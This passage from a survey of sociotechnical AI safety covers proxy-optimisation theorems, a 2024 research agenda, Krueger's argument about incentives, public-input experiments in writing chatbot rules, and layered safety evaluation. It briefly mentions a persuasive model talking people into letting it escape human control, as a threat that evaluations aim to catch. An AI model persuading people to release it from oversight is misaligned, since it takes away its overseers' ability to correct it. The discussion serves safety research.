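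The outcome also depends on where people start and how low their shares can go. Suppose the shares are 2, 2 and 8, and a law guarantees everyone at least 2 units. The optimiser changes the shares to 5, 5 and 2, and true welfare rises from 3.47 to 3.91, although the third person loses three-quarters of her share. The philosopher Sven Neth makes the same criticism in *Against Proxy Optimization*, using two features, happiness and beauty. In his example, a machine that maximises only happiness can improve the world overall, because beauty reaches its minimum before its loss outweighs the gain in happiness. He concludes that the compactness condition is too weak to guarantee harm.

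Neth also thinks the condition is too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, and incomplete goals can do damage even when such a limit exists. He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some feature missing from the goal is above its minimum today and every feasible state that puts it at its minimum is worse than today. If the condition holds, optimisation that runs to the end must leave the world worse than it was. Applied to people, the condition means that no feasible gain for everyone else can make up for reducing a particular excluded person to the lowest level. Many people would accept that, but it is a moral judgement that cannot be derived from the mathematics.

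The argument can also fail if the goods are linked. Valenzuela and Harding report that audience members at the workshop said relaxing the assumption of independent features might avoid the conclusion. Suppose the third person is a nurse who looks after the other two, so the welfare of each includes half the logarithm of her share. The optimiser still counts only the first two people, but its score now equals the sum of all three logarithms. That sum is highest when each person gets 4, so the optimiser does not reduce the nurse's share.

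This protection depends on how strong the link is. If the other two gained a tenth of the logarithm of her share instead of half, the optimiser would leave her about 1.1 units. Even with the stronger link, she gets less than she would if her own interests counted, because true welfare would then be highest with 6 units for her and 3 for each of the others. A correlation alone would protect her even less. If all three had usually prospered together but nothing forced them to, the optimiser could break the pattern whenever doing so raised its score. People whom others depend on therefore have some protection against an incomplete goal, and those most at risk are people whose welfare makes little difference to anyone the system counts.

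It is uncertain how closely real systems fit the model. In a meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), a senior reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS noted concerns about whether the results applied to current real-world settings. The theorems describe where optimisation ends but do not predict how long it takes to get there, and a company may change its objective long before then.

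Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend changing the objective. They show that a person who regularly updates the proxy can guarantee improvement, at least until several features matter equally at the margin. The guarantee requires that the machine not waste resources or change the world faster than the person can react, and that the proxy always cover the features that matter most at the time. Neth objects that people would have to measure the features they left out because they could not measure them. The objection is weaker when the missing features are people, since an excluded person can complain. For the complaint to work, somebody with the power to change the objective must listen, and that depends on institutions.

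The theorem shows why an objective should cover everyone's interests. Valenzuela and Harding also treat it as a reason to bring underrepresented viewpoints into the AI safety community. But a small group of designers could satisfy the theorem without consulting anybody if they somehow measured everyone's interests correctly. The case for consulting people still depends on the premise that they notice failures designers miss.

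### The 2024 research agenda

*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, was the year's most detailed plan. Its fourteen co-authors included the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, the alignment researchers Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, and Lambert. Most of the discussion behind it took place at the 2023 workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an alignment research centre at Berkeley. The co-authors also thanked participants in discussions at FAccT and Stanford HAI.

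They started from participants' proposals and left out those with very little support, those that nobody was available to discuss in depth, and those that did not involve new research, such as creating public institutions or changing the structure of companies. The last exclusion is reasonable for a research agenda, but it removed some of the most direct responses to Lazar and Nelson's complaint about corporate incentives and power.

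Fifteen proposals remained:

| Group | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Effective AI governance | Ways to combine people's preferences; liability law; experiments on public deliberation; democratic governance across borders; compulsory feedback from varied groups before deployment; support for whistleblowers; system designs that allow human review |
| Understanding AI systems | Interpretability; studies of AI accidents; public understanding; evaluation frameworks; tests of reward models |
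| Improving AI's social impacts | Measuring users' experiences; tools to reduce polarisation; preventing manipulation |

Some proposals apply social research to familiar problems in AI safety. Interpretability researchers, for instance, try to explain how a model reaches its outputs, but an accurate explanation may still mislead the person reading it. Curtis and colleagues want these researchers to test whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do, and whether it works for users with different cultures and background knowledge.

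They similarly suggest that accident investigators look for harmful relationships between parts of a system as well as for broken parts, since a recommendation program and its users can produce a harmful feedback loop even if neither has an obvious flaw on its own. They also recommend deciding in advance what to monitor, because investigators may be unable to reconstruct the failure afterwards.

The proposal on reward models follows Lambert's concerns at Stanford. Developers usually test a reward model by checking whether it agrees with human judgements kept out of its training. But those judgements come from many people, who may contradict one another, and a high average score can hide their disagreement. Curtis and colleagues recommend testing directly whether a reward model favours qualities such as honesty. They also ask which preferences it should include, because adding up people's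 preferences about what others do may restrict those others' freedom.

The two communities' interests overlap most clearly in the evaluation proposal. A persuasive model could spread misinformation, which worries AI ethics researchers, and could talk people into letting it escape human control, which worries alignment researchers. Both groups could use the same test of persuasion even if they disagreed about which danger was more serious.

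Safety researchers do most of the borrowing. Curtis and colleagues say they aim to extend existing AI safety work with the knowledge and concerns of AI ethics and of science and technology studies, a field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other. They do not ask what somebody who audits welfare software could learn from forecasts of loss of control, though Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had suggested this kind of exchange in 2019. Curtis and colleagues say that their backgrounds do not represent the full range of social concerns about AI, and that future work would benefit from experts in social justice, legal theory and international governance.

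### What became of the proposals

Several of the proposals correspond to work that continued up to 2026, although some of it began before the agenda appeared.

**Combining preferences.** In December 2023 Vincent Conitzer, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday held a workshop at Berkeley called Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety (SC4AI'23), and Lambert took part. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions. After the workshop, the organisers, Lambert and others argued in a position paper at a 2024 machine-learning conference that developers should use this theory when people give conflicting feedback. Researchers were still working on the subject in 2026, when Neth presented his work on proxies at a workshop on social choice for AI in Paris.

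Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, a test of reward models, in March 2024. It gives a reward model two answers to the same question and checks whether the better one receives the higher score. A harder version followed in 2025. These tests make reward models easier to compare, but the people who build them decide which answer is better, so the tests cannot settle whose preferences a model should follow.

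California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, protects certain employees of companies that build the most capable models from retaliation if they report catastrophic risks or violations of the act. Curtis and colleagues had suggested protecting people who reveal algorithmic bias as well as those who reveal deceptive, highly capable AI. The act does not cover reports of bias, so legislators adopted the part of the proposal that matters most to catastrophic-risk researchers.

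Andrew Smart and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that an explanation of a model's output may need to include its social context. For example, explaining why a program refused a welfare claim might require knowing how the agency collected its data as well as which data the model used. MINT Lab, Lazar's group at the Australian National University, lists their paper among its news on sociotechnical AI safety.

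The University of Southern California's Neely Center was already surveying Americans about their good and bad experiences on social media, and had begun to ask about language models. The share who reported using these models rose from about 10% in spring 2023 to 18% that autumn, and few reported harm. Curtis and colleagues wanted to extend the surveys to other countries, where researchers often lack such data.

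These cases are weak evidence that the agenda influenced anyone. Lambert was already studying reward models when he spoke at Stanford, and RewardBench came out too early to be a response to a document from the same spring. Such overlap was likely because a proposal survived selection only if somebody was available to discuss it in depth, and such people often work on the subject already. Curtis and colleagues posted the agenda on SSRN, a preprint site, in March 2025, and the page has recorded only 287 downloads, though people may have read copies elsewhere. The agenda is better evidence of which existing projects people from the two communities could agree to support.

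### Krueger's argument about incentives

In December 2023, David Krueger gave a talk titled *Sociotechnical AI safety* (Krueger, 2023) to fellow AI safety researchers at an event run by FAR.AI, a research organisation in the field. He used the term for an argument that gives far less weight to public participation. He was concerned about human extinction, and argued that technical solutions would not be enough because safety is expensive and the people who pay for it receive only a small part of the benefit.

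His main example was human oversight. An organisation may take weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, while an AI system could decide in milliseconds. As AI systems improve, keeping people involved will slow decisions down more and more, and companies that insist on it may fall behind those that don't. Krueger objected to the common term "alignment tax" for such burdens because it suggests that a developer can pay once and receive an aligned system, when much of the burden is finding out whether the system is safe.

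Krueger then argued that a better-aligned system could be more dangerous for a while. Nobody wants to deploy a system that ignores its instructions, but companies have a strong reason to deploy one that is useful most of the time, even though it still makes mistakes that nobody understands. He called this stage the "ditch of danger". A developer might earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is an average of 8,000 deaths, but the developer keeps the profit and bears almost none of the risk.

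Krueger said that if such systems existed, everyone would probably die very quickly. His numbers alone do not support this. A thousand independent gambles of that size would carry a total risk of about 0.1%, and it would take roughly 700,000 of them to make extinction more likely than not. His conclusion would require either far more such systems or a much higher risk from each. But the point about incentives does not depend on the exact figure, because a developer who ignores a small risk to others has the same reason to ignore a larger one.

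Krueger argued that perfect alignment would not solve the problem either. He compared a system that served only its developer to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, waking up a million times more intelligent, because it would concentrate enormous power in one place. If systems served each of their users instead, people might exploit weaknesses in laws and norms faster than society could repair them. Hadfield-Menell had reached a similar conclusion about systems aligned with a single person or organisation. He asked how to include more people's values, whereas Krueger doubted that society would act in time. Krueger noted that scientists had agreed about climate change for roughly forty years without an adequate response, and said that humanity might have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time.

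Krueger still saw a practical reason to work with AI ethics researchers. He thought technical researchers should do much more to support governance, and that people in AI ethics had relevant expertise. As far as he could tell, nobody in his own community understood the AI ethics community very well. His version of sociotechnical safety also fits Lazar and Nelson's concern with corporate incentives better than much of the agenda he co-wrote. A better test for reward models, for example, gives a company no new reason to delay a profitable release.

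### Later workshops

After the Stanford meeting, Lazar and other participants were planning a series of related events to build up the new field, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. The next session under the same label took place at FAccT in June 2024. Smart, Renee Shelby, Jacob Metcalf and others called it "What is Sociotechnical AI Safety? What Do We Want It To Be?", a title that shows the term's meaning was still open nearly a year after Lazar and Nelson's article.

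The FAccT organisers and the 2024 agenda drew on different fields. According to MINT Lab's *What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?*, the organisers wanted to broaden AI safety beyond alignment and existential risk by using systems safety engineering and studies of labour. Systems safety engineers study how accidents arise from interactions between machines, workers and organisations, in fields such as aviation. The organisers started from established research on accidents and working conditions and asked AI safety researchers to adopt it, whereas Curtis and colleagues had started from topics in AI safety and added a social dimension.

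By 2025 a similar programme had appeared under the name of governance. STAIG@CHI'25, held in Yokohama, was the first workshop on sociotechnical AI governance at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Its organisers invited papers from universities, industry, lawyers and the public sector on how stakeholders, organisations, power and cultural norms affect what AI does in the world. Lazar and Nelson had raised largely the same concerns in 2023, but researchers could now pursue them without first settling what counts as AI safety.

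## Experiments in letting the public set rules for AI models

From late 2022, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI tried out ways of asking members of the public how chatbots should behave and turning their answers into rules. Hadfield-Menell's theorem was already a reason to count everyone's interests, and Lazar and Nelson had asked who should set the terms of AI safety. The experiments showed that writing rules this way is practical, but the companies kept the final decision about the models they sold.

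### How feedback and written principles shape a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then tune it to behave as an assistant, often with RLHF, which relies on people's comparisons of its answers. Outsiders could influence this process by choosing the questions, comparing the answers, or deciding what makes one answer better than another. Companies have often hired outsiders to compare answers but set the criteria themselves. According to *Desired behaviors*, a review of the technical literature on alignment, raters commonly judge whether answers are helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic researchers chose those criteria in 2021 because the criteria were simple and memorable and seemed to capture most of what the researchers wanted from an AI system. OpenAI and DeepMind adopted them with minor changes.

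Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, relies on a written list of principles called a constitution. A language model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most friendly". A reward model then learns from these choices, as in RLHF. One advantage, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), is that the public can read and debate a constitution more easily than the separate judgements of many crowdworkers. The public could also write a constitution themselves.

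### Advice and power

People can contribute to a rule without having any power over it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-level scale for how much power a company or government has handed over to a democratic process. The scale is modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing. The company decides alone. |
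| L1 | It informs the company, which chooses the question and interprets the answer. |
| L2 | It produces finished rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance. |
| L3 | It makes binding rules. The company cannot veto them if they are feasible and within the agreed subject. |
| L4 | It makes binding rules and starts automatically under set conditions, for example when a company is about to deploy a new model. |
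| L5 | It also decides when and how such processes take place. |

At L1, participants only advise. At L2, they gain some power because the company has to justify rejecting their advice by standards it has already set. At L3, they make the decision. The scale does not measure the quality of the process. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company could bind itself to a bad decision if the participants were uninformed or unrepresentative, or if somebody could manipulate the process.

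In their 2024 research agenda, Curtis and colleagues gave a related warning about "democracy washing", in which a company uses public consultation to look democratic but still decides everything itself. To avoid this, they wanted researchers to work out what a good deliberative process requires, test processes against those requirements and publish the findings in a form policymakers can use. Most importantly, they wanted the processes to have "real power and control" over decisions. Ovadya and Luke Thorburn helped write both this agenda and the paper containing the scale.

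### STELA

Between December 2022 and March 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind asked 44 people in the United States what they found inappropriate in a chatbot's answers. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, describe how they recruited women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians, partly because these groups have a history of marginalisation. Each group met in two online sessions of four to six people. The process had four stages:

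1. **Samples.** Experts on hateful speech listed themes relevant to each group. The researchers had one chatbot provoke another into conversations on those themes, and picked ambiguous examples that people were likely to disagree about.
2. **Norms.** Participants rated six to nine conversations on a seven-point scale and explained their ratings. They then discussed the conversations for 90 minutes with a professional moderator and rated them again.
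3. **Rules.** Two researchers turned the comments into rules. When a participant said an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", for example, they wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental. After merging similar rules they had 38.
4. **Review.** Four experts checked whether the rules reflected what participants had said.

Bergman and colleagues compared the result with published rules for the chatbots Claude (Anthropic), Sparrow (DeepMind) and Llama 2 (Meta). They sorted every rule into one or more of ten categories. The table shows the share of each set that fell into six of these categories.

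| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humble | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| Respects rights | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |

The developers focused on stopping the chatbot from saying harmful things. Participants also cared about that, but more often wanted it to give fair, well-sourced answers and say when it was uncertain. In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship, and the chatbot replied that after five years in industry the user was "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant said it should have said that it could not tell and directed the user to someone who could. In another session, a participant called an explanation of the digital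 divide "partly correct" but said it ignored the poorer services states provide to Black schools.

These percentages are based on small counts, such as 10 of 47 classifications for the 21.3% on impartiality. The choice of samples also affected what people talked about. Existential risk appeared only in Claude's rules, but this is weak evidence that the participants didn't fear it, because the researchers had shown them conversations about prejudice.

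Participants had only an advisory role. They could not choose most of the samples or write the rules, and Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory. Bergman and colleagues also left open how developers should use the resulting list of rules and whether it would reduce harm better than the developers' own rules. According to Valenzuela and Harding, participants said the process helped them feel empowered. But the study did not commit Google DeepMind to changing a product.

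### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, went further in 2023 by training a model on rules from the public. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company did not track it. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because pilot runs without this filter had produced more unusable answers.

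Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

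To choose among them, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted participants into groups by how they had voted, and found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The score of a statement *s* is the product of its estimated approval rates in all the groups:

GAC(*s*) = *P*(agree | group 1, *s*) × *P*(agree | group 2, *s*)

Suppose the larger group contains two-thirds of the participants. If 95% of its members and 50% of the smaller group agree with a statement, 80% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475. The measure therefore penalises a statement that one group likes and the other doesn't.

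The effective cut-off was 0.723. Because no approval rate can exceed 100%, a statement needed the support of at least 72.3% of each group, or about 85% if support was equal in both. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, rather than deriving the cut-off from a theory of consensus. They chose 95 to match the number in Anthropic's constitution, so that the two documents would be comparable and training more likely to succeed.

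The researchers merged overlapping statements from the public and reworded them as instructions to the model. About half the concepts in the resulting public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it tended to describe good behaviour rather than prohibit bad behaviour.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. Anthropic said it used small models, the size of its Claude Instant, to save time and computing power.

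| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The differences in language, mathematics and helpfulness are negligible. Elo scores, which come from chess, convert the results of paired comparisons into points. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, so raters slightly preferred Anthropic's version for harmlessness. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant. (They label the row "harmfulness" in their table, but in their discussion they treat it as harmlessness and a higher score as better.)

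The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test whose questions give too little information for a definite answer, so a model that answers anyway may be relying on a stereotype. The improvement was comparatively large for disability. Huang and colleagues published these results as a bar chart without exact figures, and Valenzuela and Harding describe the differences as relatively small. Only one model was trained on each constitution, so it's hard to know how much of a small difference would reappear if the models were trained again.

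Surprisingly, the public model's answers on a test of political opinions resembled those of Americans less closely than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public had asked for impartiality, which led the model to decline political questions more often. Similarity to the public's opinions is a poor measure of whether a model follows the public's wishes, because people may want a chatbot to behave differently from themselves.

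Huang and colleagues also did not directly measure how well the model followed its constitution, though they found suggestive examples. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Participants could therefore choose a rule's wording without knowing how much the rule would change the model.

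Of these experiments, Collective Constitutional AI came closest to giving participants power. Their votes largely determined the research model's constitution, although the researchers chose the cut-off and moderated and reworded the statements. The public only advised on the models Anthropic sold. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one clause from the public constitution to train a deployed model. The recruitment page had overstated participants' influence by telling them they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab".

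### OpenAI's grants and surveys

In 2023 OpenAI paid outside teams to develop methods of public participation, under a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. The grants funded research on how to consult people but gave the public no decision to make. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) found no sign that the company had tried to steer the teams. OpenAI invited some of them to collaborate on its own alignment research, and many applied their methods to subjects unrelated to AI. But months after the interim reports, OpenAI had still not clearly explained how it would use the results. The paper argues that the process will be "participatory in name only" if developers decide what a model is for before they consult anybody.

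In 2025, OpenAI ran its own study, asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review answers to questions on which reasonable people might differ. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 questions and explained their choices. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company then had a language model rank the same answers using the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, agreed with the language model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

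The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it looks. OpenAI acknowledged that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Its rankings may have matched those of participants partly because of that earlier training. OpenAI also selected the questions and generated the answers, so participants could not raise subjects it had left out.

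Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went through internal review. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they meant. It also said it was less likely to change the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec. This process is L1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, but the participants' advice, unlike STELA's, affected the rules for widely used products.

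OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping a veto. Someone judging one conversation at a time may see no harm in a persuasive political message, while the company has to consider what happens if a campaign generates millions of them. Bergman and colleagues had also found, when they consulted experts, that participants' rules could conflict with human rights or the law. But these are reasons to overrule particular proposals, and a company could state them beforehand and accept all other proposals, as L2 requires.

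In January 2026 OpenAI researchers published more of the data in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which released about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 questions, many of them in participants' own words. The researchers tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Given two answers, a rater preferred the one the criteria favoured a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement with the group's combined ranking was higher, at about 75%. The criteria are therefore a better guide to what a group prefers overall than to what any one member wants. Hitzig and colleagues stated that the criteria represent participants' views and not OpenAI's, so publishing them did not commit the company to anything.

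### Majorities and national samples

At the Stanford workshop, audience members asked whether keeping only the rules with broad support would favour majority views. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* similarly describes Collective Constitutional AI as a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues had chosen group-aware consensus partly to prevent this. Their method improves on counting votes, but it protects only groups that the software detects. Suppose 50 participants with a disability all reject a statement that everybody else accepts. If the software groups them with 600 of the others, 92% of that group still approves, and the statement passes easily. The software would group them separately only if they voted differently from other people on many subjects.

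Choosing rules by consensus also leaves out difficult questions. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on a statement that an AI should put the common good above individual rights, and on another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither was included in the constitution. The trained model will still have conversations in which these values conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

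Hitzig and colleagues met the same problem with a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one criterion, the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Under another, it should include the relevant Islamic context. Both criteria had positive average ratings and are in the full dataset, but neither is in a shortened version limited to at most four compatible criteria per question. The researchers say that the shortened version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

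Participants at Stanford discussed the alternative of training several models on different constitutions. OpenAI has also suggested that it could define more than one set of default behaviours. This would give minorities more of what they want from their own chatbots, but it would not help when one person's chatbot affects somebody else, for instance by writing propaganda about them. Bergman and colleagues avoided majority voting by consulting marginalised groups separately, but this method requires someone to choose the groups. A member of the Stanford audience asked whether the white working class should be one of them.

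STELA and Collective Constitutional AI recruited participants only from the United States, and neither team claimed to speak for the world. Huang and colleagues explained that several of them lived there and knew the country, while Bergman and colleagues wanted moderators and reviewers with local knowledge. OpenAI improved on this by recruiting from 19 countries, but about a third of its participants lived in the United States, leaving an average of fewer than 40 in each of the others. Everyone also had to read English. Larger samples would help, but they wouldn't settle whether a model should follow the same rules everywhere or adapt to each country.

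### Who set the rules in 2026

By 2026 public input had a modest role in one leading company's rules for its models and no clear role in another's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism that would help "keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how it behaves. "Feedback" is accurate, because in 2025 the company's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt.

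Anthropic replaced its list of principles in January 2026 with a long description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the document is part of Claude's training data and that the models use it to generate more, such as simulated conversations to which it applies. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues list several Claude models as co-authors on the title page of *Claude's Constitution* (2026) and thank external reviewers there, but mention no public vote or panel. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, the outside contributors included experts in law, psychology and philosophy. Experts can improve a document without representing the public, so Anthropic had moved away from the public input of its 2023 experiment.

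*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the *California Law Review*, argues that Anthropic's new constitution for Claude makes the company the final authority, above the businesses that build on Claude and above its users. It also argues that such a thorough document can seem to settle questions the public should still be debating, such as whether armies should use AI to choose bombing targets. A writer for Lawfare was more hopeful, because Anthropic had published the text and seemed to invite comment on it, but asked whether outside examiners would ever have the authority to amend it.

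Some researchers accept the objection that companies should not run such processes alone. Huang and colleagues wrote that their work did not cover decisions about how a company is organised or governed, and could do harm by distracting from those decisions. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control should extend to a system's infrastructure, objectives and design. Participants in all these experiments could say how a chatbot should talk about politics but were not asked whether the company should build a more powerful one.

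Ovadya and colleagues defend company-run processes as a start. They argue that sharing power over important decisions would harm a company less than reacting to new regulation, a forced break-up or a loss of public trust. They don't estimate these harms, and a company that doubts it will face any of them has little reason to give up control. The first step could still be small. Ovadya and colleagues note that a company can limit a binding process to one subject and a fixed period, such as two years. For example, OpenAI or Anthropic could let a representative panel write the rules on political persuasion for that long, and publish in advance the only grounds on which the company would reject them.

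## Evaluating people and institutions together with the model

Collective Constitutional AI compared how two models scored on tests, but the tests could not show how either model would affect its users. Two of STELA's lead researchers, Stevie Bergman and Nahema Marchal, were also working on that problem at Google DeepMind. In October 2023 their team proposed studying an AI system's users and the society around them, as well as testing the system itself.

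### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) cites Lazar and Nelson among those who had identified a gap in safety research. Developers mostly tested technical parts, such as the training data and the model's output. The paper instead divides evaluation into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Each layer covers more of the context in which people use a system than the one before.

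Their own worked example is misinformation. False medical advice from a chatbot is a simple case of it:

| Layer | What evaluators could do | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Ask the model several thousand medical questions with known answers, in several languages | How often it is wrong, and for which patients |
| Human interaction | Have people use the chatbot to decide whether their symptoms need a doctor | Whether they describe the symptoms properly, believe false answers and act on them |
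| Systemic impact | Compare hospital admissions and trust in doctors before and after a health service adopts the chatbot | Whether the errors add up across a population, and who suffers from them |

Evaluations at different layers can rank the same systems differently. Suppose chatbot A gives false advice in 4% of its answers and chatbot B in 2%. A shows its sources and tells users to check with a pharmacist, so only one in ten users who get false advice act on it. B sounds so confident that half of them do. Out of 1,000 answers, A leads to 4 harmful decisions and B to 10, although a capability test would rank B as safer. Neither the error rate nor the count of harmful decisions measures wider effects. If the health service closes its telephone line because the chatbot is cheaper, people without a smartphone lose access to advice even if the chatbot never makes a mistake.

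According to Weidinger and colleagues, evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and no layer matters more than the others. Some harms are too small to detect in a single conversation and become visible only across a population. But systemic effects are the hardest to measure, because so much else in a society changes at the same time, and the direct effects may be unknown until after release. Until then, evaluators have to rely on forecasts or experience with similar technologies, which limits how much the systemic layer can inform the decision whether to release a model.

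### Which layers researchers had tested

Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of. Few tested more than the model's capabilities. Several of the same researchers then systematically searched academic databases, companies' technical documents and public submissions. The resulting paper, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), covers more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. Most still tested the model alone. Studies of human interaction or systemic impact were rare, though somewhat more common for a few subjects, such as economic and environmental harm.

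Coverage was also narrow within the capability layer. Only four evaluations dealt with audio output and none with video. Of the 95 evaluations of stereotyping and toxic language, 23% measured whether a model linked occupations with men or women. Rauh and colleagues trace how this became a standard test of bias. Researchers wrote two of the best-known question sets, Winogender and Winobias, to test whether programs could work out whom a pronoun refers to without relying on gender stereotypes. Others reused them to measure bias in large language models generally, and later researchers applied the same idea to image generators. Discrimination by religion, age, disability or class received much less attention.

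Evaluations neglect context partly because testing a model alone is more convenient. Anyone with access to a commercial model can send it questions automatically, whereas studying its users requires recruiting them and takes time. Companies also tend to publish capability tests when they launch a model, and others copy those tests. Rauh and colleagues point out that methods for studying context already exist in fields such as human-computer interaction, economics and ethnography.

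Their count covers only publications in English and ends in 2023. It also does not measure the quality of evaluations, and one careful field study may reveal more than fifty benchmarks. But a later overview, *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), describes a similar pattern. Most safety evaluations examined single answers to prompts chosen by researchers. Those that involved people or longer conversations usually had testers try to provoke harmful output, so they revealed little about users who mean no harm, such as a patient who trusts a wrong answer.

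### Social-impact evaluation

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, presented a related framework at the Stanford workshop. She and her colleagues had developed it with 30 experts from industry, universities, government and civil society. As Valenzuela and Harding describe it, the framework separates what evaluators can examine in the technical system from what they have to study among people:

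- **In the system:** bias and stereotypes; cultural values and sensitive content; unequal performance; privacy; financial costs; environmental costs; and the labour costs of preparing data and moderating content.
- **Among people and in society:** trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and the natural environment.

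The list includes people who never use the product. An evaluator who studied only the medical chatbot's patients would miss the workers who filtered disturbing material out of its training data. For each category, the framework describes what to evaluate and where current methods fall short. Environmental evaluations, for example, often count the carbon emitted in training and running a model but omit the energy and water used to manufacture the hardware.

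Members of the Stanford audience doubted that such evaluations would change anything, because companies that evaluate their own models may mainly want more profitable ones, and because it was unclear which of the many available evaluations mattered most. Solaiman answered that the effect depends on the subject. She said a finding that a model is likely to promote terrorism would carry more weight than most. If she is right, better measurement alone will not get present harms taken as seriously as security threats.

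The question of who does the evaluating led to a further project, which Solaiman advised. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) mapped what social-impact evaluations cover and what they miss, distinguishing evaluations by developers from those by outsiders.

### Tracing a loss through an organisation

A list of impacts does not explain how they come about, so some researchers turned to systems safety engineering. The organisers of the 2024 FAccT session also wanted to bring this field into AI safety. Older engineering methods examine each part of a system separately and add up the results, so they can miss accidents caused by interactions between parts. In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a model of accidents based on how a whole system is controlled. She and John Thomas later turned it into a method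 called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) outlines the method's four steps. Suppose a health service uses a chatbot to answer patients' questions at night, and the chatbot can transfer urgent cases to a nurse. The analysis could run as follows:

1. **Define losses and hazards.** The loss is that a patient dies or suffers lasting injury because treatment came too late. The hazard, a condition that could lead to that loss, is that a patient with urgent symptoms has no contact with a clinician.
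2. **Map who controls what.** Managers set the product team's budget and targets. The team decides how serious symptoms must seem before the chatbot transfers a conversation. The chatbot advises the patient and can call the nurse. Information also flows back: the chatbot receives the patient's messages, the team reads transcripts, and the managers see monthly costs.
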